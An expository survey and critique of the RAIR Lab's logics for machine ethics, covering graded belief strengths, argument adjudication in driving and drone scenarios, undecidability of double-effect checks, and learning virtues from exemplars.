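When a figure copies its two waves, Cogito concludes outright that the figure is its reflection. It cannot conclude that this is merely likely, because an agent in DCEC either believes a statement or does not. Ethical decisions often turn on statements about which an agent is unsure. Double effect, for example, requires the good in an act to outweigh the harm, and a robot that is fairly sure a building is empty has to determine whether that is sure enough to demolish it. All-or-nothing belief also copes badly with disagreement. If one sensor reports an empty building and another reports people inside, a robot that accepts both reports believes every statement whatever, because agents in DCEC believe all the consequences of their beliefs. (The corrections, counterexamples and arithmetic below are not the lab's unless a sentence credits it with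 them.)

### The trouble with probabilities

Probability theory is the established way to grade beliefs, but the lab had reasons not to rely on it alone. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote that it is hard to get precise probabilities for statements such as "I believe that Jack believes that φ". They also cited evidence that lay people struggle with raw probabilities, and they wanted a system that could explain its uncertainty in plainer terms. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, the lab added that people seldom reason with probabilities and rarely do so correctly when they have to.

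Beliefs about beliefs also increase the number of probabilities a designer must supply. In the storm story, suppose the home agent has a probability that a storm is coming and another that Jo expects one. These two numbers do not determine the probability that a storm is coming *and* Jo does not expect it, which the agent needs to know before it warns her. Twenty statements can be true or false in 1,048,576 combinations, and each combination needs a probability unless the designer can assume that some of the statements are independent. DCEC's operators can form an unlimited number of new statements, such as statements about what Jo believes the home agent believes.

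### Five strengths of belief

The system in *Strength Factors* attaches a number from 1 to 5 to the belief operator, so B²(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at moment t with strength 2. The levels come from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. He based them on the relation "more reasonable than", which compares believing a statement, believing its negation, and *withholding* judgement (believing neither).

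| Level | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | withholding on φ is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | some presumption in favour | believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 3 | beyond reasonable doubt | believing φ is more reasonable than withholding |
| 4 | evident | level 3 holds, and the agent is certain of anything that is more reasonable to believe than φ |
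| 5 | certain | level 3 holds, and nothing is more reasonable to believe than φ |

The printed formula for level 4 has "there is a ψ" where it should have "for every ψ". With "there is", ψ can be φ itself. Believing φ is never more reasonable than believing φ, so the condition always holds and level 4 is equivalent to level 3.

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, which is no use to a program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it in three clauses:

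1. If both statements have a probability for the agent, the more probable one is more reasonable.
2. If at least one has no probability but the agent can prove both from its background Γ, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable. The cost could be the proof's length or the time needed to find it.
3. If at least one has no probability and at least one is not provable, the more reasonable statement is the one that requires the smaller change to Γ. A change can add formulas and remove others, and the result must be consistent and prove the statement.

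The third clause lets the system grade even statements the agent knows to be false. For an agent who knows it did not rain last week, "it rained last week" is still easier to accept than "the moon is made of cheese".

The murder example also uses the third clause. A detective is certain that either Alice or Bob committed a murder at moment 3, that the murderer owned the gun at that moment, and that Alice owned it at moment 0. The detective can prove Alice guilty by adding only that the gun did not change hands, but proving Bob guilty requires adding an event, such as Alice selling him the gun. The second addition is more complex, so the detective has some presumption in favour of Alice's guilt. If the detective becomes certain that Alice kept the gun, her guilt follows without any change to Γ, and the belief rises to "beyond reasonable doubt".

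Complexity is a doubtful guide to likelihood. If Alice deals in guns, she may be more likely to sell one than not, even though a sale takes more formulas to describe.

The clauses can also conflict. Suppose φ is more probable than ψ, χ has no probability, and none of the three is provable. Suppose also that ψ requires the smallest change to Γ, χ a larger one, and φ the largest. Then φ is more reasonable than ψ by clause 1, but by clause 3 ψ is more reasonable than χ and χ is more reasonable than φ. The ranking is circular, although the paper requires it to be transitive.

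A conclusion has the strength of its weakest premise, and the premises' strengths may differ by no more than a set number of levels, normally two. When an agent perceives something, it then believes it with strength 5.

### The lottery paradox

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test the system on a paradox that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A lottery has a trillion tickets, exactly one of which will win. An agent who knows this believes that some ticket will win. But ticket 1 has only one chance in a trillion of winning, so it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same holds for every other ticket. By R_B, the agent combines these trillion beliefs and concludes that no ticket will win, which contradicts what it knows.

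In their solution to the lottery paradox, the agent is certain, at level 5, that some ticket will win. Each ticket is more likely to lose than to win, so the agent believes with strength 2 that it will lose. Combining these beliefs yields a belief of strength 2 that no ticket will win. Because this belief and the certainty that some ticket will win are three levels apart, the agent cannot use both in one inference and so cannot derive a contradiction from them.

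However, the same paper proves that a belief at any level is also a belief at every lower level. The agent's certainty that some ticket will win is therefore also a belief of strength 2, and the rule can combine it with the belief that none will. The definition of level 2 already rules out holding both beliefs at that level, since each would have to be more reasonable than the other.

If the agent were forbidden to lower its strengths in this way, it could not conclude that no ticket will win, because that step needs the premise that the lottery has no tickets beyond the trillion. The agent is certain of this premise, and certainty is too far from level 2. But it would still believe with strength 2 the long statement "ticket 1 loses, and ticket 2 loses, and so on" through the last ticket. That statement has probability 0, so by clause 1 the agent should believe its negation. The difficulty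 comes from the weakest-premise rule, which keeps the strength of a conjunction the same as tickets are added, even though each added ticket makes the conjunction less probable.

The solution also depends on assigning a low strength to the belief that each ticket will lose. Most people would say it is beyond reasonable doubt, which is level 3, that a ticket with one chance in a trillion will lose. At that level, these beliefs would be exactly two levels below certainty, and the rule would allow the agent to combine them with certain beliefs. Clause 1 gives them level 2, the same level it would give the belief that a ticket will lose in a three-ticket lottery. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the system a work in progress and list comparing it with other uncertainty systems as one of the remaining tasks.

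### Cognitive likelihood and IDCEC

The lab later widened the scale. Its page about the calculus lists a nine-valued logic of strength as in development, but the papers from 2020 onwards use thirteen values, from −6 to 6. Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2022), in *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI*, name the values from 0 upwards:

| Strength | Name |
|---|---|
| 6 | certain |
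| 5 | evident |
| 4 | overwhelmingly likely |
| 3 | very likely |
| 2 | likely |
| 1 | more likely than not |
| 0 | counterbalanced |

Negative values express belief against a statement, so strength −2 for rain is the same as strength 2 for no rain. Levels 1 to 5 here do not correspond to those in the earlier system, which included "beyond reasonable doubt" and placed "evident" at 4 instead of 5.

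Giancola (2023) presents this framework as Cognitive Likelihood in his Rensselaer doctoral dissertation, *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*. His example is a driver whose light has just turned green and who sees a car on the left accelerate towards its red light. She judges it highly likely that the car will run the light, without computing how often accelerating cars do so, and waits. The framework belongs to a new logic, the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC). "Inductive" means that premises can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

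Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, print the rules that IDCEC adds to DCEC:

- An agent that perceives φ afterwards believes φ with strength 4.
- If an agent's beliefs are jointly consistent and prove φ, the agent believes φ with the strength of the weakest of them.
- Strength σ for φ goes with strength −σ for ¬φ.

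The consistency requirement replaces the limit of two levels and fixes one of DCEC's worst faults. An agent that watches someone throw a trolley switch twice still has two incompatible predictions, but it can no longer combine them to prove arbitrary statements. If both predictions are based on what it saw, both have strength 4, and no published rule favours the more recent one.

These rules only help if the designer also removes some old ones. The 2021 list keeps R_B for beliefs without a strength, so contradictory beliefs of that kind still imply everything. It also keeps R1, by which an agent knows whatever it perceives. Since knowledge implies truth in DCEC, the cautious strength of 4 makes little difference while R1 applies. (The list does correct two errors in the March 2017 rules, the misprint in R10 and the missing order of moments in R5.)

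The lottery paradox returns in another form. Suppose the agent is certain that one ticket will win, but believes of each ticket, with strength 4, that it will lose. The beliefs about all the tickets except the last are consistent with that certainty, and together with it they prove that the last ticket will win. The agent therefore believes with strength 4 both that the last ticket will win and that it will lose. The same reasoning works for every ticket.

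The 2021 rule covers only strengths from 0 to 6. The 2022 paper states it without this restriction, and it gives wrong results for negative strengths. For example, if an agent thinks rain very unlikely, at strength −3, the rule assigns the same strength to "rain or the building is empty", because "rain" proves it. The agent must then think it very likely that neither part is true, and so concludes from a belief about rain alone that there are people in the building.

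### How one argument defeats another

In IDCEC, as in the event calculus, new information can overturn a conclusion. Each argument's conclusion has a strength. When two arguments reach contradictory conclusions, the one with the stronger conclusion defeats the other.

Giancola and colleagues show this with the Nixon Diamond, a standard example in AI. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are pacifists. He was also a Republican, and Republicans are not pacifists. Their reasoner has these beliefs:

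| | Quaker argument | Republican argument |
|---|---|---|
| General belief | all Quakers are pacifists: 4 | no Republicans are pacifists: 3 |
| Belief about Nixon | he was a Quaker: 1 | he was a Republican: 5 |
| Conclusion | he was a pacifist: 1 | he was not a pacifist: 3 |

Nixon's parents were both Quakers, which in the paper's view makes it at most likely that he was one, while he was formally registered as a Republican. The Republican argument therefore wins, with strength 3 against 1. The paper rightly stresses that the method matters more than the verdict, since the other side would win if the belief that Nixon was a Quaker had strength 4.

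The general beliefs are also questionable as written. A strength of 4 for "all Quakers are pacifists" means that the statement is overwhelmingly likely to have no exceptions. The reasoner presumably means that any given Quaker is overwhelmingly likely to be a pacifist, but the calculus has no separate way to write this.

ShadowAdjudicator, a companion to the deductive ShadowProver, searches for such arguments and decides between them. Giancola describes its algorithm in the dissertation and applies the framework to autonomous driving and to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* compares the program to a judge who rules between a proponent and an opponent, except that any number of agents can submit arguments. The RAIR Lab's publication list gives the location of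 the source code as the ShadowAdjudicator repository on the lab's GitHub account, and in 2022 the lab called the program open-source and under active development.

*Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to the death of the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous car, in March 2018. About 5.6 seconds before the collision, the Uber car's radar detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier path each time, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary.

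The proposal gives the car two reasoners and an adjudicator. One reasoner repeats the software's mistake and concludes, at strength 1, that there is no need to brake. The other retains the pedestrian's path regardless of how she is classified and concludes, at strength 2, that the car must brake. The adjudicator picks the stronger argument, and the car has about 4.85 seconds to avoid her.

ShadowProver found simplified versions of the two arguments in 0.35 and 0.32 seconds, but the elements needed for the full proofs were not yet implemented. The researchers also chose the strengths themselves. They justified a strength of 2 because it reflects several observations, but the weakest-premise rule cannot raise a strength as evidence accumulates. Keeping track of the woman's path would have saved her, and a car that did so would not need to overrule a second reasoner that lacks a memory of earlier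 observations.

### Drones over a hospital

The 2021 paper applies adjudication to double effect. A NATO squad suspects that terrorists are planning an attack from an old hospital and considers destroying the building, but there may be civilians inside. Bringsjord and colleagues take the other conditions of the doctrine as settled and leave the adjudicator only one, that the net utility of the act exceeds the threshold γ. It receives four reports:

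1. A high-altitude drone detects nobody and believes that the building is empty.
2. A low-altitude drone has a bug. When somebody walks through a doorway, it reports a person who is both inside and not inside, and the adjudicator infers that it withholds judgement.
3. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon.
4. The squad patches the low-altitude drone, which looks through a window and sees two civilians with a car engine.

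Here the strength of the adjudicator's belief has a separate scale of four levels, based on what the other agents believe. Level 1 requires that at least one other agent believe the statement. Level 2 also requires that believing it be more reasonable than withholding belief, and level 3 that believing it be more reasonable than believing its negation. Level 4 requires that every agent believe it. The verbal definition makes a position more reasonable if more agents hold it. The formula requires only that at least one agent hold the position if any agent holds its rival, so a single believer is enough against any number of opponents.

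The table gives the strength of the belief that the act *fails* the utility condition:

| Reports so far | Published level | By the printed formula | By counting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first row depends on whether "every agent" includes agents that have not reported yet. The published level after two reports fits neither version. At that point nobody believes that the act passes, so a belief that reaches level 2 automatically reaches level 3. With the printed formula, the radar's single vote would also give level 3 to the opposite belief, that the act passes.

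The adjudicator's verdict that the squad may not destroy the building is sensible, but the two votes supporting it contradict each other. In both, the condition fails, but the high-altitude drone's reason is that nobody is inside, while the patched drone's is that civilians are inside. The radar and the patched drone both indicate that the building is occupied, which is good evidence that the high-altitude drone is wrong. Without its vote, the vote is tied one to one.

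The verdict would also have been the same if everyone had agreed that the building held only terrorists, because the paper assigns that case a utility of exactly γ and the condition requires more than γ.

The faulty drone case also shows a problem with the calculus in this example, a small fragment of DCEC. In it, an agent believes everything that can be proved from its beliefs, even if those beliefs are inconsistent. A drone that believes a contradiction therefore believes both that the act passes and that it fails, instead of withholding judgment. The inference rule of IDCEC would avoid this because it requires consistency.

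Bringsjord and colleagues expect readers to object that Arrow's theorem, and similar results by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about merging judgements, rule out such an adjudicator. They reply that their adjudicator is a "philosopher king" that weighs the agents' arguments instead of merely collecting their votes. But the four levels depend only on who believes what. Because the adjudicator doesn't examine the arguments, it misses that two of its witnesses disagree about whether anyone was in the building.

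ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to reason about each report, and the lab acknowledges that it implemented only part of the scenario.

### Strengths and stakes

Levels of likelihood are ranked but have no numerical values. "Very likely" is stronger than "likely" by an unspecified amount, and neither can be multiplied by a number of lives. The doctrine of double effect requires such a calculation whenever the outcome is uncertain.

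Suppose that destroying a building saves 5 people if there are no civilians inside and kills 100 if there are, and that the chance of civilians is 10%. It is then 90% probable, or very likely, that the good outweighs the harm, but the expected result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 lives. A robot that acts on any belief it considers very likely would destroy the building. The 2021 paper sets no minimum strength of belief for acting. The lab could require a stronger belief where more is at stake, but the robot would then still have to weigh likelihood against harm.

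The car has the same problem. If the argument for braking had strength 1 and the argument against it strength 2, the adjudicator would let the car drive on, even though braking needlessly only delays the car by a few seconds and failing to brake can kill someone.

The weakest-premise rule also makes long arguments look stronger than they are. Ten independent assumptions, each 90% probable, have only about a 35% chance of all being true, but under the rule a conclusion that needs all ten is as strong as any one of them. This would affect an ethical argument that relies on many assumptions about an enemy's plans.

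Other researchers use numerical probabilities. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) uses Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. It compares plans using a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, which involves imagining looking back on a decision after each way it could turn out, and tests the method on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. This handles risk better than levels of likelihood do, provided someone can supply the probabilities. But a standard Markov decision process has no formulas for what one agent believes about another, and such formulas are DCEC's main strength. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) likewise says that autonomous agents must learn to deal with other people's beliefs and intentions. It describes a unified architecture for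 ethical reasoning and learning as an open challenge.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the levels are *calibrated*, meaning that statements an agent calls likely turn out true about as often as the word suggests, and less often than those it calls very likely. The levels have no published probability ranges, so there is not yet a standard to test them against. Giancola and colleagues accept that their approach is not "cognitively adequate" until experiments show that people reason in the same way, but they leave those experiments to cognitive scientists. The original motive for the scale was that people would understand it better than raw probabilities, and this claim also needs testing. A simple experiment could have some participants read "likely" and others read "70%" before making the same decision.

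## Expressive power and undecidability

Graded beliefs, first-person terms and counterfactuals each allow a designer to write down something that a simpler logic cannot express. The lab regards this expressive power as the great advantage of its calculi. In the akrasia paper, which *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* reprints, Bringsjord and his co-authors claimed that no other computational logic has the same facilities for mental states and self-reference. But the more a logic can express, the fewer questions about it a computer is certain to answer, and the tests for double effect and akrasia depend on the questions that suffer most. (The translations, worked examples and repairs below are not the lab's unless a sentence credits it with them.)

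### Four requirements

Govindarajulu and colleagues set four requirements for a logic of ethics. It must have operators for beliefs, intentions and obligations (R1), attach a time to each (R2), express first-person beliefs (R3) and have quantifiers for comparing actions (R4). The fragment C¹ meets three of these requirements.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already used similar reasoning against rival programs for double effect. They called Pereira and Saptawijaya's work "truly excellent" at the propositional level but considered that level too weak. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and has no names, predicates or quantifiers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that double effect requires quantifying over utilities and applying mental operators to quantified statements.

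The first three requirements do not need first-order logic. One can add operators for belief and duty to propositional logic and attach them to a finite list of agents and moments. The three statements distinguished in the example of Jack, the amnesiac in the cabin, would become three different propositional letters.

The case for first-order logic therefore rests on R4, which is weaker than it looks when an agent has few options. With three possible acts, "this act is better than every alternative" amounts to two comparisons joined by "and". The utility condition F2 adds up numbers for particular fluents, so with a finite horizon it is a finite sum that a program can compute without quantifiers.

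### Which examples need quantifiers

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models both trolley problems with a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values. In the switch case, four variables record whether the one man is alive, whether the five men are alive, where the tram is and which way the lever points, giving 24 possible states. The footbridge case has two variables and four states. The agent's intention is the goal of its plan, that the five men be alive. The conditions for double effect are close to C1 to C4.

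Their formalism can also replay a plan with one effect left out. If we leave out the one man's death after the agent pulls the lever, the five still survive, so his death is a side effect. If we leave out what the push does to the man on the footbridge, he stays there and the tram kills the five, so the harm is a means. Because this test removes the harm but keeps the man, it avoids the problem the lab's definition has with victims who matter for some other reason. However, one value, *deadOnTrack*, covers both the man's death and his position on the track, so the modeller has assumed that neither can occur without the other. Lindner and colleagues also give the act of pushing itself a negative value, so it fails the first condition of double effect whether or not the harm is a means.

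A finite system can also give reasons for its verdicts. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on the same approach and extracts these reasons, for example that a plan is impermissible because it includes lying and lying is bad.

Most of the lab's own examples would survive the same treatment:

| Example | Survives in a finite propositional model? | Why |
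|---|---|---|
| Switch and push | yes | the people, tracks and moments are fixed |
| The detective and the knife | yes, with an operator for knowledge | two possible worlds are enough |
| Akrasia: Robert and the sparkbot | yes | one robot, one prisoner and two acts |
| Floridi's pills | yes | three robots, two kinds of pill and five moments |
| Sally and Anne | yes, at any one level of belief | all levels together take infinitely many statements |
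| The lottery | only in principle | it needs a letter for each of a trillion tickets |
| Asimov's first law | no | it covers people and harms that nobody has listed |

The table does not refute R4. Its examples are small because they are demonstrations, but a robot on a hospital ward will meet patients its designers did not know about. Designers could still write general rules with quantifiers and have a program expand them into propositional rules for the people and objects present. This fails when the rules generate endless new objects, such as a next moment after every moment, or when relevant people are not yet in view.

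### Why no program can decide every case

A type of question is *decidable* if some algorithm gives a correct yes or no in every case. Provability in propositional logic is decidable because a formula with n letters has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and a computer can try them all. The search always ends, but it may take a long time, as Stenseke (2023) illustrates in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with a salad bar where every combination of ingredients has its own taste. At a billion combinations a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days, and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years by mistake.)

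First-order formulas can be about infinitely many things, so there is no finite list of cases to try. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a computer can list all possible proofs, shortest first, and check each one. It will eventually find a proof if φ follows from Γ, but may search forever if φ does not. Such questions are *semi-decidable*, meaning a program can confirm every yes answer in finite time but not every no answer.

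Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is provable. Turing's proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H solved this problem. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. First-order formulas can describe the steps of any program, so for each program we can write a formula that is provable exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding first-order provability would therefore solve the halting problem.

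DCEC inherits this result. Once R10 is corrected, the modal rules prove nothing new about purely first-order matters, because deleting the operators turns any such proof into a first-order one. A method for deciding DCEC would therefore decide first-order logic as well. (With the misprint in R10 left in, the calculus is decidable, since every formula is provable and the answer is always yes.)

A program that lists all DCEC proofs will still find any proof that exists, though ShadowProver's published loop does not list them all. This guarantee also assumes that the designer writes out the event calculus's default, that nothing else happens, as ordinary axioms, as the lab did for its trolley simulations. If the prover could instead assume whatever it failed to refute, even finding a proof would depend on establishing that some other proof does not exist.

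Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that first-order provability is undecidable, but they present the consequence as "efficiency issues", which are only part of the difficulty. A faster computer finds existing proofs sooner, but when no proof exists, the search may still run forever.

### Conditions that require the absence of a proof

Several of the lab's tests require that something *not* be provable:

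| Condition | Holds if | Risk when a search stops early |
|---|---|---|
| F2 and F3a | a proof exists | forbidding a permissible act |
| F3b; F1 and F4 as corrected | no proof exists | permitting an impermissible act |
| D1 to D6, D7a and D8 | a proof exists | missing a case of akrasia |
| D7b | no proof exists | finding akrasia where there is none |

Double effect needs both kinds of condition, so no search is guaranteed to confirm that a passing act passes or that a failing act fails.

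The second row is the dangerous case. Under F1, an act passes if no prohibition is provable, so if the designer counts a failed search as a pass, a weak prover can let the robot perform prohibited acts. In the 2006 proposal by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, a robot performed only acts that it could prove permissible, so a weak prover made it too cautious.

To see how this happens, take the switch case and add a rule that nobody may throw the switch if track 2 leads to a crowded depot. Let *next(x)* be the track that comes after x:

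1. For every track x, *leads(next(x))* → *leads(x)*.
2. *leads(track2)* → O(a, t, σ, ¬*happens(action(a, throw), t)*).

These premises do not prove the prohibition, as F1 requires, because they do not imply that any track leads to the depot. But a prover that works backwards from the prohibition needs *leads(track2)*. By premise 1, *leads(next(track2))* would be enough, so it searches for that, then for *leads(next(next(track2)))*, and so on without end.

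Adding a third premise, that the thousandth track after track 2 leads to the depot, makes the prohibition provable in about a thousand steps, and throwing the switch then fails F1. Until the search reaches that track, it runs exactly as it did without the premise. A robot that stops after 500 steps therefore has the same evidence in both cases. If it treats the timeout as a pass, it throws the switch in both and breaks the rule in the second.

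A better prover would detect that, without the third premise, no proof could show that a track leads to the depot, and it would stop with the right answer. But by Church and Turing's theorem, every correct prover runs forever on some cases, and no program can recognize all of those cases in advance.

A *counter-model*, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, can settle some of them. In this example, the counter-model is a single circular track, which comes after itself and does not lead to the depot. Deleting the operators and replacing duties with falsehoods, as in the earlier consistency proof, would turn any proof of the prohibition into a first-order proof of a contradiction from premise 1 and "track 2 does not lead to the depot". Both statements are true of the circular track, so the prohibition cannot be proved and the act passes F1.

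The lab once relied on counter-models. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that we know a formula is not provable because somebody has found a counter-model, and they recommended Paradox, a program that searches for models. In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly rejected model-based reasoning for DCEC. They report that ShadowProver verified F1 and F3b in the trolley cases but do not explain what counted as verifying that no proof exists. The verdicts are correct in these cases because no premise forbids either act.

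Searching for counter-models does not solve the problem in general, because programs like Paradox look for finite models and some consistent premises have only infinite ones. For example, if every moment has a later one, "later" is transitive and no moment is later than itself, there must be infinitely many moments. Limiting time to a finite horizon helps with this too.

### What stays out of reach

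DCEC cannot express some principles, so giving its prover unlimited time would not help with them. Asimov's first law is an example, because it covers every harmful state of affairs and DCEC cannot quantify over formulas. DCEC can quantify over fluents, which are objects in the logic, so it could express a weaker law about every fluent that injures somebody. This law would miss harms that only a modal formula describes, such as a patient's false belief that her son has died, unless the designer added a fluent for each.

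Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would also like agents to know that an act complies with double effect, but this takes a predicate for provability. A short derivation shows why adding one is risky. Suppose DCEC had a predicate *Pr(φ)* for "φ is provable", with two natural rules: whatever is provable is true, and whatever one has proved is provable. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, in any language that can express elementary arithmetic, a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable". Then:

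1. If *Pr(G)*, then G. By the rule that whatever is provable is true.
2. If G, then not *Pr(G)*. By the construction of G.
3. Not *Pr(G)*. From 1 and 2.
4. G. From 3, by the construction of G.
5. *Pr(G)*. From 4, since we have now proved G.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The usual remedy is to give up the rule that whatever is provable is true, but F1 then conflicts with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one formula is unprovable also proves consistency. Suppose Γ implies that an agent knows that Γ does not prove a certain prohibition. By R4, Γ would then prove that the prohibition is unprovable, and so prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

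A designer can avoid this by having agents reason about a smaller set of premises. An agent could know that the background does not prove the prohibition once all statements about proofs are removed. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord planned to add such knowledge to an extended dialect of DCEC, but they did not say how.

### The replies

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software or formalize physics routinely face undecidable problems and overcome them. This is a good reply for conditions that require a proof. But when a verification program finds no proof, engineers can treat the result as "unknown" and examine the software again. F1 and F3b would need a similar third outcome. The 2006 rule that a robot suspends its behaviour and consults people would provide one if a timeout triggered it, but there is no time to consult anyone at a trolley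 switch.

They also propose a library of reusable proof patterns. Bringsjord and colleagues predicted in 2006 that such libraries would become as routine as those of programming languages. Arkoudas and Bringsjord built reusable methods for the false-belief task, but the lab does not seem to have published a library for ethics or measured how much time one would save. Such methods make proofs easier to find, but they don't help show that no proof exists.

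Only some restrictions on the language restore guaranteed answers. The fragment C¹ remains undecidable because it contains all of first-order resolution. Bringsjord and colleagues note that Horty's deontic logic, which the lab used for its hospital robots, is decidable. They implemented and demonstrated it but gave no running times in 2006. The finite planning models are also decidable. Checking whether a plan contains a forbidden act takes time proportional to the plan's length, but checking whether it has the best possible outcome belongs to a class of problems believed to take exponential time in the worst case. Stenseke finds similar obstacles for most problems that arise in ethical theories, so giving up quantifiers would not make machine ethics easy.

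The lab's layered design calls the DCEC prover only after faster methods have failed. This saves time on ordinary cases but leaves the prover with the hardest ones, where its search is most likely to run out of time. The lab used a version of this design in the akrasia demonstration but appears to have published no figures on how often the faster methods settle a case.

A more direct remedy is to rewrite the conditions so that each requires a proof. F1 would require a proof that no prohibition applies, and F3b a proof that the agent does not intend the harm. A timeout would count against the act instead of in its favour. Some of the necessary information is already available, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require any system under test to disclose what it does and does not intend, and a planner with an explicit goal does so automatically. However, designers would have to write down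 what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, and a robot would refuse harmless acts that they forgot to list. Refusal can also be harmful, since two people die in the switch case if the robot does not act.

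## Objections to the calculus as a basis for machine ethics

Even a prover with unlimited time can only work out what follows from its premises. Somebody has to supply the duties, put a number on each outcome and describe the situation in formulas. Critics of machine ethics have objected to each of these steps, and the RAIR Lab has answered some of them better than others. (The counterexamples and derivations below belong to neither side unless a sentence credits somebody with them.)

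### Where duties and values come from

The trolley simulations take the duty to save P1 and P2 and the utilities as premises, and these can decide the verdict. Each death counts as −1, and with the horizon at moment 10, throwing the switch scores 8 relative to doing nothing. If the designer counted P3's death as −3, perhaps because P3 is a child, the score would be −2 and the act would fail F2. Nothing in DCEC favours one number over the other, so a critic can say that the proof only reflects the designer's moral judgement.

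Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept that people have to supply the ethics. Their method has four steps and isn't tied to any one ethical theory. People choose a theory and a code that falls under it, such as the Nuremberg Code. They then automate reasoning with that code, build this reasoning into an operating system, and install the result in a robot. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu set out the method in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023), a position paper written with two outside researchers, Vivek Nallur and Louise Dennis, which presents each side's views separately and then compares them.

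This is a reasonable reply, since few people would want a robot that invented its own duties. The prover can also still do useful work, such as finding consequences of a code that the people who wrote it had not noticed. But one example, given to illustrate how a program can check a proof, shows how much depends on the choice. It describes a rule by which a robot ought to do something because a human has commanded it to. The published lists have no rule that produces duties in this way, so this one would fill a gap, but the robot would then be only as ethical as the person giving the orders.

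### Learning from admirable people

The lab has also suggested that a machine could learn good conduct by watching good people. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) gave a first sketch, which the paper on virtuous machines developed later that year. In virtue ethics, the best act is the one that a virtuous person would perform. Govindarajulu and colleagues follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that we learn moral words much as we learn "water". We can use "water" correctly without a definition if we know which stuff it refers to. Similarly, in her view, we recognize good people by admiring them, and then study their traits.

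The formal version has four parts:

1. A learner admires somebody's act if the act pleases the learner, and the learner believes that another agent performed it and that its total utility is positive.
2. An agent is an *exemplar* for a learner who has admired it at least n times.
3. A *trait* pairs a kind of situation with a type of act. An agent has the trait if it has performed such acts in at least m situations of that kind.
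4. A learner who believes that an exemplar has a trait acquires it. From then on, whenever the situation arises, the learner performs the act.

The learner generalizes from particular situations to a kind of situation by replacing the details that differ with a variable. If the exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and with Jill, the learner concludes that one should be honest when talking with anyone. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose this method because people learn virtues from a few examples, whereas statistical learning usually needs many.

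They extended ShadowProver with these definitions and tested it on a small market. Agent a has a new item and an old one, and describes both correctly. Agent d watches, and when somebody asks about a third item, d also answers correctly. The prover took 3.6 seconds. However, they included as a premise that d regards a as an exemplar, so the test did not cover admiration, the part of the theory that is supposed to identify good people.

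The trait that d learned is also weaker than honesty. It makes d describe an item's condition if d believes the description and also believes that giving it has positive utility. If admitting that an item is old would do more harm than good, the trait does not make d admit it. The version in the earlier 2018 paper has no such exception.

Utilities therefore appear in both the trait and the definition of admiration. A learner who believes that swindling does more good than harm can admire swindlers and learn to swindle. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the nature and source of the utility functions among their open questions. The earlier paper adds up a separate utility for each agent to get the overall utility, but these individual utilities are also "either acquired or given to us".

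Part 4 lets the learner copy any trait of an exemplar, so someone who admires a shopkeeper's honesty may also learn the shopkeeper's habit of smoking after every sale. It also concludes that the learner acts, not that the learner ought to, so a learned trait adds no duties or prohibitions for the double-effect test to use. If honesty requires the learner to speak and kindness requires silence, the theory implies that the learner does both, which is a contradiction. Replacing "performs the act" with "ought to perform the act" would fix this, since DCEC allows conflicting duties until an agent recognizes them.

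### Deriving duties from reasons

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object to systems that learn rules from ethicists' intuitions, because intuitions respond to irrelevant cues and ethicists disagree with each other. They try to derive ethical rules from what it means to act for a reason. On their account, an act follows a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and a good reason for one person is a good reason for anyone in the same position. A plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it.

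For example, a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone in his position did the same, the shop would lock its watches away and nobody could get away with it. His plan therefore fails the test, even though nobody has listed theft as wrong.

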